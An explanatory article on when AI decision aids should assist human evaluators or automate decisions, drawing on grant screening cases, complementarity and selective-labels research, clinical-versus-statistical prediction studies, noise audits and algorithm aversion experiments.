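# Human-in-the-loop design for AI decision support: when to assist a human evaluator and when to automate

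## What does it mean to assist an evaluator rather than replace one?

Human-in-the-loop design means building an automated process so that a person takes part in its decisions. Organisations must decide how to do this whenever they use AI to help judge a case, such as a job applicant, a patient's scan, a defendant, a grant proposal, a student's essay or the output of another AI system. An evaluator is a person whose job is to judge such cases. A decision aid gives the evaluator a score, a recommendation or an analysis and leaves the decision to them. Organisations usually say they keep an evaluator because the person may catch the machine's mistakes and because someone ought to answer for the result. However, an evaluator may be answerable for decisions without improving any of them.

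### Five ways to divide the work

A research funder might have 1,000 applications and money for 50 awards. Its reviewers will spend most of their time on proposals that won't be funded, and an AI system could score all 1,000 overnight. The funder can combine the reviewers and the AI system in quite different ways.

An AI can assist an evaluator by making recommendations and leaving the decisions to a person. The la Caixa Foundation, a Spanish charity that funds biomedical research, uses AI to flag proposals that look too weak for peer review, and people read each flagged proposal and confirm or reverse the flag. The foundation receives 500 to 700 applications a year and uses about 200 remote reviewers. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* that human experts must be free to confirm or reverse every rejection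 the algorithm proposes, while unflagged proposals go on to peer review. In the 2025 round, according to Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the system flagged 122 of 714 applications and two human reviewers reinstated 46. Each reinstatement was an override, a decision by the evaluator that departs from the AI's recommendation.

The AI can instead give a second opinion. The officer scores the application unaided, and if the AI's score is very different, the application goes to another reader. After testing six models on 2,267 British applications, Yusuf (2026) suggests similar uses in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*. Funders could use the scores to check their reviewers for bias, or in place of one reviewer among several.

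The AI could also decide the clear cases and pass the rest to people. It might reject the 300 applications that it confidently rates as hopeless and leave the other 700. CRANE, a cybersecurity network that the public funder UK Research and Innovation supports, did something close to this in 2026, when its AI tool rejected half the proposals in a funding call before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026).

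An AI can also assist by gathering information for a person to judge. For example, it might list earlier work on the topic without giving a score. The European Research Council (ERC) draws the line roughly here. Its guidelines in *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) allow reviewers to use AI to search for information on a proposal's topic, but not to assess the proposal's merit or to summarise it as a substitute for reading it in full.

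Finally, the AI can decide all 1,000 cases, with staff reading only the applications whose rejection is appealed. Undeserving winners have no reason to appeal, so this process reveals only wrongful rejections. CRANE ended up with an unplanned, collective form of appeal when academics protested and it agreed to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

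Assistance is any arrangement in which the evaluator decides after seeing the AI's output, whether that output is a recommendation, a second opinion or gathered information. Under automation, the AI's output settles the case without a human decision, even if there is a right of appeal. Selective automation combines the two by letting the AI decide the cases on which it is confident and leaving the others to people. For an applicant in the half that CRANE's tool rejected, the original decision was fully automated, however carefully people reviewed the other half. These labels describe who formally decides, so an officer who confirms 170 flags in an hour without opening the files counts as assisted, even though the AI is in effect making the decisions.

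Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They separate four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. At the funder, searching for related work is acquisition, scoring an application is analysis, proposing a rejection is selection, and emailing the applicant is action. The ERC's rule fits this scheme well. It lets reviewers automate some acquisition but keeps analysis with the person, which is why it forbids an AI summary even when the model runs on the reviewer's own computer and leaks nothing. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. Checking a machine's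 rejections for mistakes, for example, is a different job from reading applications for promise.

### What a perfect chooser could gain

Whether any of these arrangements yields better judgements depends on who makes which errors. Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than the better of the two alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as

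L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)},

where L is the error that each makes on the same set of cases. This is a demanding test. Suppose evaluators are right 65% of the time alone and 68% of the time with help from an AI that scores 70% by itself. The AI has helped them, and the organisation would still have made fewer mistakes without them.

An example shows how much room there is for complementarity. A person and an AI separately judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and someone later establishes the right answers.

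| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 55 | 10 | 65 |
| Human wrong | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The human scores 65 and the AI 70. Both are right in 55 cases, only the human is right in 10, and only the AI is right in 15. A perfect chooser, who always knew which of the two to believe, would therefore score 80. Choosing can't help in the 20 cases that both get wrong. The perfect chooser beats the AI by 10, the number of cases that only the human gets right.

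The result holds generally. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of cases that only the human gets right the opportunity, Ω. It calls the share that only the AI gets right the risk, R, because siding with the human in those cases would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If B is the share that both get right, the human's accuracy is B + Ω, the AI's is B + R, and the perfect chooser's is B + Ω + R. The better of the two sources scores B + max{Ω, R}, so the most that a chooser can add to it is min{Ω, R}, the smaller of Ω and R.

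An organisation cannot calculate this ceiling from the accuracy scores alone. If the human scores 65 and the AI scores 70, the AI might be right wherever the human is, in which case Ω is zero and the human's answers add nothing. Or both might be right on only 35 cases, the minimum possible, and then a perfect chooser would score 100. To find the ceiling, the organisation has to test the human and the AI on the same cases and count all four outcomes. Shi and colleagues did this for people and an AI model on AI oversight tasks and found an opportunity of 12.7% and a risk of 15.5%, not far from the invented figures above.

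Real choosers fall short of the ceiling because they do not know which answer is right. In the example, the human and the AI disagree on 25 cases, and the AI is right in 15 of them. Tossing a coin over each disagreement would get 12.5 of them right on average, for a total of 67.5, which is worse than the 70 from always following the AI. To beat the AI, an evaluator who sees its answers must choose the right answer in more than 15 of the 25 disagreements. Equivalently, more than half of the evaluator's overrides must be right, because each one that corrects an AI error adds a point to the AI's total and each one that spoils a correct answer removes a point.

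Selective automation replaces this case-by-case choice with a rule. In one version that Shi and colleagues tested, the system uses the AI's answer unless the AI's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, in which case it uses the human's. This rule approaches the ceiling only if low confidence picks out the cases that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right.

The ceiling is also limited because it assumes a choice between two finished answers. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a team can arrive at an answer that neither member started with. If an officer estimates a project's cost at €400,000, the AI estimates €600,000 and the true figure is €500,000, their average is exactly right. Exchanging information can also lead to a new answer when a case allows more than two. An AI that only gathers information gives the evaluator no verdict to accept or override, but what it finds may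 let the evaluator solve one of the 20 cases that the evaluator and the AI would each have missed alone.

### What counts as the right answer

All these calculations require knowing the correct answers. Ferrario and colleagues stress that complementarity is measured after the fact, using past cases whose truth is known, and that an evaluator cannot use it to decide whom to believe in the case at hand. For many kinds of evaluation, the correct answers are themselves in doubt.

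Some tasks have an outcome that anyone can check, such as whether a borrower repays a loan or a defendant comes to court. Medicine has instrument readings, such as raised blood troponin, which indicates a heart attack. The consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* warn that even measurements can be biased, since an instrument may work better for some groups of patients than for others. They also describe labels based on a proxy, such as using the cost of a patient's care to represent how much care the patient needs. An AI that predicted cost perfectly could still be wrong about need.

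Researchers who study complementarity prefer tasks with reliable reference answers. Shi and colleagues accepted a data set only if at least 90% of its reference answers were correct and an AI model used for screening scored below 70% on it. The second condition leaves people something to contribute, but it also means that the results describe tasks on which AI was known to struggle. An organisation whose AI is already 95% accurate should expect much less room for people to improve on it.

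In other tasks the only answer key is expert judgment, and experts may agree very little. Yusuf compared AI scores with those of the original reviewers using rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Scores from two human reviewers of the same applications correlated at 0.24 on average, and the best model's scores correlated with individual reviewers' at 0.19. Both figures are low, but the model agreed with a reviewer almost as much as another reviewer did. Members of the final funding panels agreed more with one another, at 0.38, while the AI's correlation with them was only 0.14, which is why Yusuf would not hand it the panel stage. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, was small and dated by late 2026, and a stronger one might agree with the experts more closely. Even then, the experts could be wrong, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report the concern that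 an algorithm that reproduces reviewers' scores may also reproduce their biases. Their own funder's reviewing was far from stable. In its 2020 round, the average proposal moved 3.79 places in a field of 12 between remote review and interview.

A third group of tasks has several defensible answers. *Artificial or intelligent?*, a paper on choosing medical students, describes "the criterion problem": people don't agree on what makes a good doctor, so an algorithm has no agreed target to train against. Grant funding may be moving the same way. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* warns that AI agents could flood funders with high-quality proposals and leave them making largely arbitrary choices. If 120 of the 1,000 applications deserve one of the 50 awards, two officers can pick entirely different winners without either making an error. Accuracy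 then can't settle whether a person or a machine should choose, but it still matters whether they treat similar applications alike and who has the standing to set the funder's priorities.

Even a perfect answer key doesn't show how much each error matters. If 50 of 1,000 applications receive awards, a system that rejects everything agrees with the final result 95% of the time but is useless. In the four-outcome table, a missed discovery and a wasted hour of reviewing each count as one error, so an organisation that cares more about one of them has to give it more weight.

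### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even when a decision can be checked against a real outcome, that outcome may be missing for many cases. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether they would have returned, and an employer never sees the work of people it doesn't hire. Past decisions therefore determine which outcomes are available for comparing the decision maker with a machine. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same problem in medical testing, lending, child welfare and student placement.

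In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company on small loans as a graduate student. He could check the AI where it was stricter than the loan officers, because the officers had made the loan and the company knew whether the borrower had repaid. Where the AI was more lenient, no loan had been made, so there was no repayment outcome to check it against.

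Missing outcomes can make it impossible to tell whether the human or the AI makes fewer errors. Suppose that loan officers and an AI consider 100 applicants. Both approve 50 and both refuse 20. The officers approve another 10 whom the AI would refuse, and 6 of these default, so on this group the officers make 6 errors and the AI makes 4. The officers refuse the remaining 20, whom the AI would approve, so the records don't show whether these applicants would have repaid. Overall, the AI makes 22 fewer errors than the officers if all 20 would have repaid, but 18 more if all would have defaulted.

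Looking at similar applicants who did get loans may not fill the gap, because officers also act on things they never write down. Two people with identical files may have made very different impressions in an interview. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem for judges. Its methods give a range of possible results, which narrows to a single figure only under added assumptions, chiefly that the recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing.

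One way around the problem is to use differences in how lenient judges are. Lenient judges release more defendants, so more outcomes are known. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this in a method called contraction. It starts with the defendants whom lenient judges released and has the algorithm choose which of them to detain, until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The algorithm's failure rate can then be compared fairly with the stricter judge's.

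Another way is to run an experiment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw an algorithm's bail recommendation. Nobody can observe how many of the people who had to post cash bail would have behaved well without it. But randomisation makes the total number of people who would behave well without cash bail about equal in the two groups. If judges who see the recommendation release ten more of these people, they must impose cash bail on ten fewer, and the unknown total cancels out. The trial can therefore measure the difference in error rates between judges with and without the AI, but not either error rate itself. This assumes that defendants do not know whether the judge saw the recommendation, since knowing might change their behaviour.

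For the AI acting alone, the same data give only an upper and a lower bound. The gap between them depends on how often the human refuses someone the AI would accept. In the Dane County cases that the judge decided without seeing the algorithm's recommendation, the judge imposed cash bail when the algorithm advised against it in 89 of 943 cases (9.4%). That is few enough for the bounds to be informative, and D’Amour explains how combining the two groups tightens them further.

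Grant screening has the same blind spot. In 2025, la Caixa turned away 76 proposals before peer review and funded 34 of the 638 that were reviewed. If the 76 had been as strong as the others, about four would have won funding. They were presumably weaker, but no one knows how many would have won. The foundation could estimate that number by sending a random sample of flagged proposals to reviewers who do not know about the flag, though this would use some of the reviewing time that the system was meant to save.

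## How reliable are evaluators working alone, and why do they trust gut feel?

How much an AI can add to an evaluator's work depends on how good that work is without it. Researchers have studied this since the 1920s by comparing a person's predictions with a formula's, such as how a student, patient or prisoner will turn out, and checking both against what happened. The person usually relies on gut feel, an overall impression formed without an explicit rule for weighing the evidence. The formula weighs the same items the same way every time. Most of these formulas are simple enough to work out by hand.

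### Gut feel against fixed rules

The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Pollock quotes Meehl's tally in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them, and in all but one a statistical formula did about as well as the clinician or better. In one of these studies, a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted students' first-term grades by putting their school rank and aptitude test score into an equation. Counsellors had the same two numbers, as well as further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. For men, the clerk's predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.45 and the counsellors' at 0.35. For women, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.69. Neither difference was statistically significant,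 so Meehl treated the result as a tie, but the counsellors' extra evidence and hours of interviewing had not made their predictions more accurate than the clerk's.

Meehl cautioned that nearly all his studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and that he knew little about how skilled the clinicians were. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) later combined 136 studies from medicine, psychology, education and other fields, and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that the formula was clearly better in 46% of these comparisons, the two were close in 48%, and the clinician was clearly better in under 6%. A 2006 synthesis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues found similar proportions across 48 predictions, with 52% favouring statistical methods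 and 10% favouring clinicians. Ties are therefore about as common as wins for the formula, but even in a tie the formula has the advantage of costing less than the evaluator.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) is the best summary for hiring and admissions. It covers 17 studies, with 25 samples, in which people and a formula combined much the same evidence about applicants. Formulas predicted job performance with a correlation of 0.44, against 0.28 for people. For university grades the figures were 0.58 and 0.48, and for promotion 0.42 and 0.36. A formula looks better than it is when researchers test it on the same people they used to set its weights, and these figures only partly correct for that. Under a stricter correction, the formulas' correlation for job performance falls to 0.40 and their advantage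 for promotion disappears.

The people in these studies knew the jobs and organisations, and many had seen more about the applicants than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer hiring three applicants in ten loses a quarter of the benefit of its selection system when people combine the evidence by judgement. In one exception, a sample of 38 graduate students, faculty ratings correlated with later success at 0.74 and the formula at 0.54. All these correlations cover only the applicants who were selected, who differ less from one another than the whole field did. Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to correct for this, but they expect a correction would widen the gap between formula and judgement.

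### Why simple rules win

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the advantage of formulas over human judges hardly depends on finding the best weight for each piece of evidence. He compared judges with several kinds of formula, including some whose weights he drew at random, fixing only whether each item raised or lowered the prediction. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in four of his examples. For the last column, researchers fitted the weights to one set of cases and tested them on another.

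| Task | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, predicted in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights, which put every item on a common scale and add them up, beat the judges in every row and the fitted weights in three of the four. Fitted weights pick up accidents of the sample they come from, and Dawes estimated that they need 15 to 20 past cases per item before they overtake equal ones. Using the wrong weights also changes the results little. If two items are unrelated, a formula that counts the first double and one that counts the second double still correlate at 0.80. The last row, where the judges were an admissions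 committee, is less certain because Dawes could use committee ratings for only 23 students. The committee had already used its ratings to choose those students, which narrows the range of the ratings and weakens any correlation.

A person still has to choose the items and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thought that experts were good at this but bad at combining the items. His best illustration is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, in which doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression equation that combined their coded features did.

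*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) isolated the errors evaluators make when they combine evidence. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each used 11 personality test scores to rate how likely each of 861 patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted the psychologist's own ratings, without using the true diagnoses. When he checked the equations against those diagnoses, 86% were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When he built each equation from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, 72% were still more accurate.

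An imitation can beat the original because of how a judge's accuracy breaks down. Goldberg used this equation, in which r is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the truth, and G measures how closely the judge's implicit weighting agrees with that best one. Rₛ measures how consistently the judge applies the implicit weighting from case to case, and C captures any insight in the judge's departures from it. The imitation never departs from the weighting, so its accuracy is G·Rₑ, which for the typical psychologist was 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's Rₛ was 0.77, and this inconsistency lowered accuracy by about 0.07. Insight raised it by less than 0.05, which was not enough to make up the loss, so the psychologist's accuracy was 0.28.

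Dawes gave the judges less credit for this result. Random weights do about as well as an imitation of the judge, so he attributed the imitation's success mostly to applying any sensible weights consistently, rather than to the judge's skill in choosing them. He knew of one published case in which imitations did not beat the judges. In that study, 43 loan officers tried to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers averaged 74% correct and their imitations 72%. After Goldberg rescaled the skewed financial ratios in the data, 72% of the imitations beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone gave 80% correct predictions.

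### Bias and noise

Goldberg blamed boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction for the fact that one clinician may rate an identical profile differently on another day. Variation of this kind is noise, as are differences between evaluators who judge the same case. Statistical bias is the average error in one direction. For repeated judgements of a case, the two account for all of the error when it is measured as the average of the squared mistakes:

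mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

Suppose an insurance claim is really worth €100,000 and four adjusters value it at €90,000, €100,000, €120,000 and €130,000. In thousands of euros, their average is 110, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. The values lie 20, 10, 10 and 20 from that average, and the mean of those squared distances, the noise variance, is 250. The squared bias and the noise variance add up to 350, which equals the mean squared error against the true value, since the errors are −10, 0, 20 and 30. Removing the bias would reduce the mean squared error to 250, while removing the noise would reduce it to 100.

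Noise does not even out when some adjusters go too high and others too low, because the squared errors add up. An insurer that quotes one customer too much and another too little may lose the first customer and lose money on the second.

An organisation can measure noise by giving several evaluators the same case and comparing their answers. It doesn't need to know the right answer, which is a great advantage in fields such as grant reviewing, where the right answer is in doubt. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran such a noise audit at an insurance company and later described it in *Noise* (2021), written with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. The company's staff wrote realistic, routine cases, and about 50 underwriters priced them. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman as explaining that one scores a pair of underwriters by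 dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. In an example from Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise*, one underwriter sets $9,500 and the other $16,700, so the difference of $7,200 is 55% of the average of $13,100.

strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a median difference of 55% between the company's underwriters and 43% between its claims adjusters. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected among experts, the median answer was 10%. The underwriting and claims figures come from one company and from constructed files, so they don't show how noisy another employer's staff are. But large disagreements also occur elsewhere. In a study of criminal sentencing described in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen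 judges differed by 3.5 years.

Averaging several independent judgements reduces noise without any formula. Averaging the judgements of four adjusters who work separately cuts the noise variance to a quarter, from 250 to 62.5, but leaves the squared bias at 100. In Goldberg's data, the average rating of all 29 psychologists correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.31 for the typical imitation. Imitating the average brought no further gain, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. The drawback is that 29 people must read every file.

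### When intuition can beat a rule

Recht argues that comparing people with formulas favours the formula almost by definition. In Meehl's comparisons, the questions have a few possible answers, both sides receive machine-readable data, and both are scored on their average success. Under these conditions, everyone with the same file should receive the same prediction. If a fraction q of them have the outcome, and the score is the squared difference between forecast and result, the best forecast for each person is q.

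Imagine 100 prisoners with identical files, of whom 30 will reoffend. Forecasting 30% for each gives a mean squared error of 0.21. An evaluator who has met them might instead forecast 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half. If these impressions are unrelated to who reoffends, the error rises to about 0.25. If the impressions are accurate, and 5 of the first 50 and 25 of the second 50 reoffend, the error falls to 0.17. So the evaluator can beat the best possible formula based on the file, but only by knowing something that is missing from it. A real formula is easier to beat, because it may rest on too few cases or on a population that has since changed. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay fixed for decades although they lose their value within years. Kuncel and colleagues are less worried about this in hiring, where the main dimensions of job performance have been stable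 and a formula still works with its weights somewhat off.

Meehl's example of missing knowledge is a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. A table of past Fridays doesn't account for the broken leg, so anyone who knows about it is right to ignore the table. Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such exceptions, but insisted that someone should count how often they are right when they think they have noticed one. Always predicting the cinema is right on 90 Fridays in 100. An observer who overrides that prediction 12 times and is right 8 times raises the score to 94. Another observer who spots the same 8 exceptions but also overrides the prediction wrongly 12 times lowers it to 86.

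A broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because it is rare, plain to see and almost decisive, unlike a candidate's weak handshake. The clinicians in most of the studies had information that the formula lacked and still did no better, which suggests that they often treated weak evidence as decisive. But the studies mostly deal with routine cases, so they provide less evidence about an evaluator who learns one decisive fact, for example that an applicant's poor grades date from the year of a parent's death. Formulas also miss less evidence now, because language models can read the notes and letters that a person once had to turn into numbers, although they still can't use what nobody wrote down.

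Intuition can do more than spot exceptions, and some experts have good reason to trust theirs. Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied how fire commanders make decisions, started with opposing views of intuition and set out where they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and much of nursing can meet both conditions, but picking stocks and forecasting politics years ahead do not, however experienced the forecaster. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people feel just as sure of an intuition when neither condition holds. They cited an earlier review that found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance among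 admissions officers, court judges and people who select staff.

The feedback condition explains why that second group does so badly. A recruiter may wait a year to learn how a new employee has done, and learns nothing from rejected applicants.

### Why evaluators resist rules

Evaluators may receive feedback that makes their judgment look better than it is. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides that a table will tip badly, serves it carelessly and gets the small tip he expected. Similarly, an admissions officer takes credit when a favoured candidate flourishes, although much of that success is due to the course itself. People also remember a striking case that the formula got wrong better than the many it got right.

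In *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection* (2008), the industrial psychologist Scott Highhouse traced employers' preference for intuition to two beliefs. The first is that job performance can be predicted almost perfectly, so a formula's visible error rate looks like a defect that a shrewd interviewer could avoid. The second is that people get better at judging others with experience. Dawes had met the first belief in a university dean. A formula's predictions correlated at 0.4 with later ratings, compared with 0.2 for the committee's, but the dean dismissed the formula with "Twice nothing is nothing," assuming that something better must exist.

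Evaluators also trust gut feel for reasons that have less to do with accuracy. Meehl's 1986 list, which Pollock reproduces, includes fear for one's job, professional self-image and the feeling that an equation treats a person as an object. Meehl had little sympathy for the last reason. He thought it unethical to charge people more for a worse forecast because it felt warmer. Recht is more sympathetic, because doctors and judges may weigh benefits that no score records, and the person affected by a decision cares about their own case rather than the average.

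Dawes also recalls a hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using Goldberg's diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although no clinician was known to do better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people chose whether a cash bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. One task was to predict how well MBA students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They forgave similar mistakes more easily when a person made them.

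*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same three researchers, reported a way to soften the reaction. Participants predicted students' scores on a standardised test. Many more of them chose to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and it made little difference whether they could move each forecast by ten percentile points or only two, so they seemed to need only a little control. Because more of them relied on the model, their forecasts improved.

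Logg, Minson and Moore reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In their experiments, people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. They moved further towards identical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks ranged from guessing someone's weight from a photograph to forecasting the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living did not show this preference. They gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

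What participants had seen of the algorithm's performance explains much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues' participants usually got advice without learning how accurate it was, while those in the 2015 experiments had watched the model err. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021) varied this directly in *Watch Me Improve*. People relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know, and a difference appeared only after they became familiar with an adviser that made mistakes. Preferences also depend on the task. Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 163 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* and concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a human. Recruiters, doctors and judges usually believe that each case is different, so they are likely to resist a rule even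 where it predicts better than they do.

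## Do decision aids make evaluators more consistent?

Evaluators who would resist being replaced by a formula may accept the same formula as advice. If they all take some account of its score, their judgements should differ less from person to person, but will not necessarily be more accurate. A decision aid can have three separate effects: evaluators may agree more with one another, agree more with the AI, or be right more often. Both kinds of agreement are much easier to measure than accuracy, so managers may be tempted to use them as a substitute for it.

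Suppose the four adjusters who valued the €100,000 insurance claim each see an AI's estimate of €130,000 and move halfway towards it. Their valuations change from €90,000, €100,000, €120,000 and €130,000 to €110,000, €115,000, €125,000 and €130,000. With valuations measured in thousands of euros, the noise variance falls from 250 to 62.5. But the average valuation rises from €110,000 to €120,000, further from the true value of €100,000, and the mean squared error rises from 350 to 462.5.

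### One score in front of a whole panel

The AI in that example was badly wrong, but a shared score can make a panel less accurate even when the AI is more accurate than any single evaluator.

Suppose unaided evaluators make independent errors with a variance of 100. An AI gives everyone who judges a case the same score, which has an error variance of 64, and each evaluator averages that score with their own judgement. Averaging halves each error, which divides its variance by four, so the evaluator's own error contributes 25 and the AI's contributes 16. One evaluator's expected squared error falls from 100 to 41. This is also lower than the AI's 64, so the pair achieves complementarity.

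Now suppose the organisation averages the judgements of n evaluators. Their personal errors partly cancel. The AI's error is the same in every judgement, so it doesn't cancel at all:

unaided panel: 100/n

aided panel: 25/n + 16

| Evaluators on the panel | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 41 |
| 2 | 50 | 28.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 22.25 |
| 5 | 20 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | 18.5 |

The two formulas are equal when n is about 4.7. The aid therefore helps panels of up to four and harms panels of five or more. No panel that uses it this way can get its expected squared error below 16. On any one case, the AI's error works like a statistical bias, even if its errors average out over many cases.

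A noise audit would miss the problem. The variance of the difference between two evaluators' judgements is 200 without the aid and 50 with it, so the audit would show a three-quarters fall in noise variance, even for a panel of five that had become slightly less accurate. The aid also weakens any procedure that uses disagreement as a warning. For example, two evaluators might discuss a case whenever their judgements are more than 15 points apart. If their errors are normally distributed, they will discuss 29% of cases without the aid and only 3% with it. Their shared error never triggers a discussion because it moves both judgements in the same direction.

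These results assume that neither the evaluators nor the AI is biased on average, that the AI's errors are unrelated to the evaluators', that every evaluator gives the score a weight of one half, and that the panel averages its members' judgments without discussion. They also assume that unaided evaluators make independent errors, which is probably the least realistic assumption. People with the same training tend to make some of the same mistakes, and a panel can't average those away either. If the evaluators share more than about 21 of their 100 points of error variance, the aid helps panels of every size, as long as the AI doesn't make the same mistakes. An AI trained on those evaluators' past decisions may well make them.

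The harm to large panels comes from counting the score too heavily, but the score still contains useful information. If five evaluators judge the case unaided and the organisation then adds the AI's score once, with a weight of about 24%, the expected squared error is about 15, compared with 20 for the unaided panel and 21 for the panel whose members each saw the score. The best weight for a lone evaluator is about 61%. The right weight therefore depends on how many other people are judging the case, which an individual evaluator may not know.

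### What evaluators do with their discretion

Evaluators differ in how much weight they give an aid's score. Some follow it closely and others override it often, which brings back some of the variation that the aid removed. That variation is worthwhile only if the overrides reflect information that the score lacks.

In hiring, decision aids mostly don't seem to make evaluators more consistent. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test gave each applicant a colour, from green for the strongest to red for the weakest, but managers could still hire a red applicant they thought was a good fit. Workers with green scores stayed 11% longer than those with moderate scores, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Testing vs. Discretion*, and workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those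 hired without it. Hoffman and colleagues also compared managers who had similar pools of applicants, and found that the more often managers appeared to go against the test, the worse their hires were on average.

If managers had mainly been acting on things the test did not measure, such as an applicant's manner in the interview, the managers who overrode it most should have done at least as well as the others. The result concerns each manager's average, so some individual overrides may still have been good. It also relies mainly on how long hires stayed, so a manager who cared more about friendliness than turnover would look worse without having made a mistake by their own standards. Hiring records can also mislead, since a strong applicant who turned down the job may look like one the manager passed over.

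Judges in Virginia differed from the algorithm for a more principled reason. They were systematically lenient to young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. The state gave judges scores that predicted whether people convicted of felonies would reoffend, but left the sentence to them. A 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports this leniency, and also reports that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences than before and those with lower scores received shorter ones. But there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) likewise detected no gain in public safety and no reduction in imprisonment.

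Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, but youth also raises a defendant's predicted risk. Judges who all apply that principle will therefore agree with one another while departing from the algorithm systematically rather than at random. Stevenson and Doleac read this pattern as a sign that judges had objectives the score doesn't account for. If so, closer agreement with the algorithm would make sentences better at preventing crime but worse at serving something else the judges valued. We can't tell from the scores whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

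Bail decisions have a narrower aim, so researchers can more easily classify an override as right or wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges' overrides with an algorithm's recommendations, using methods that account for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of the overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They appeared to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

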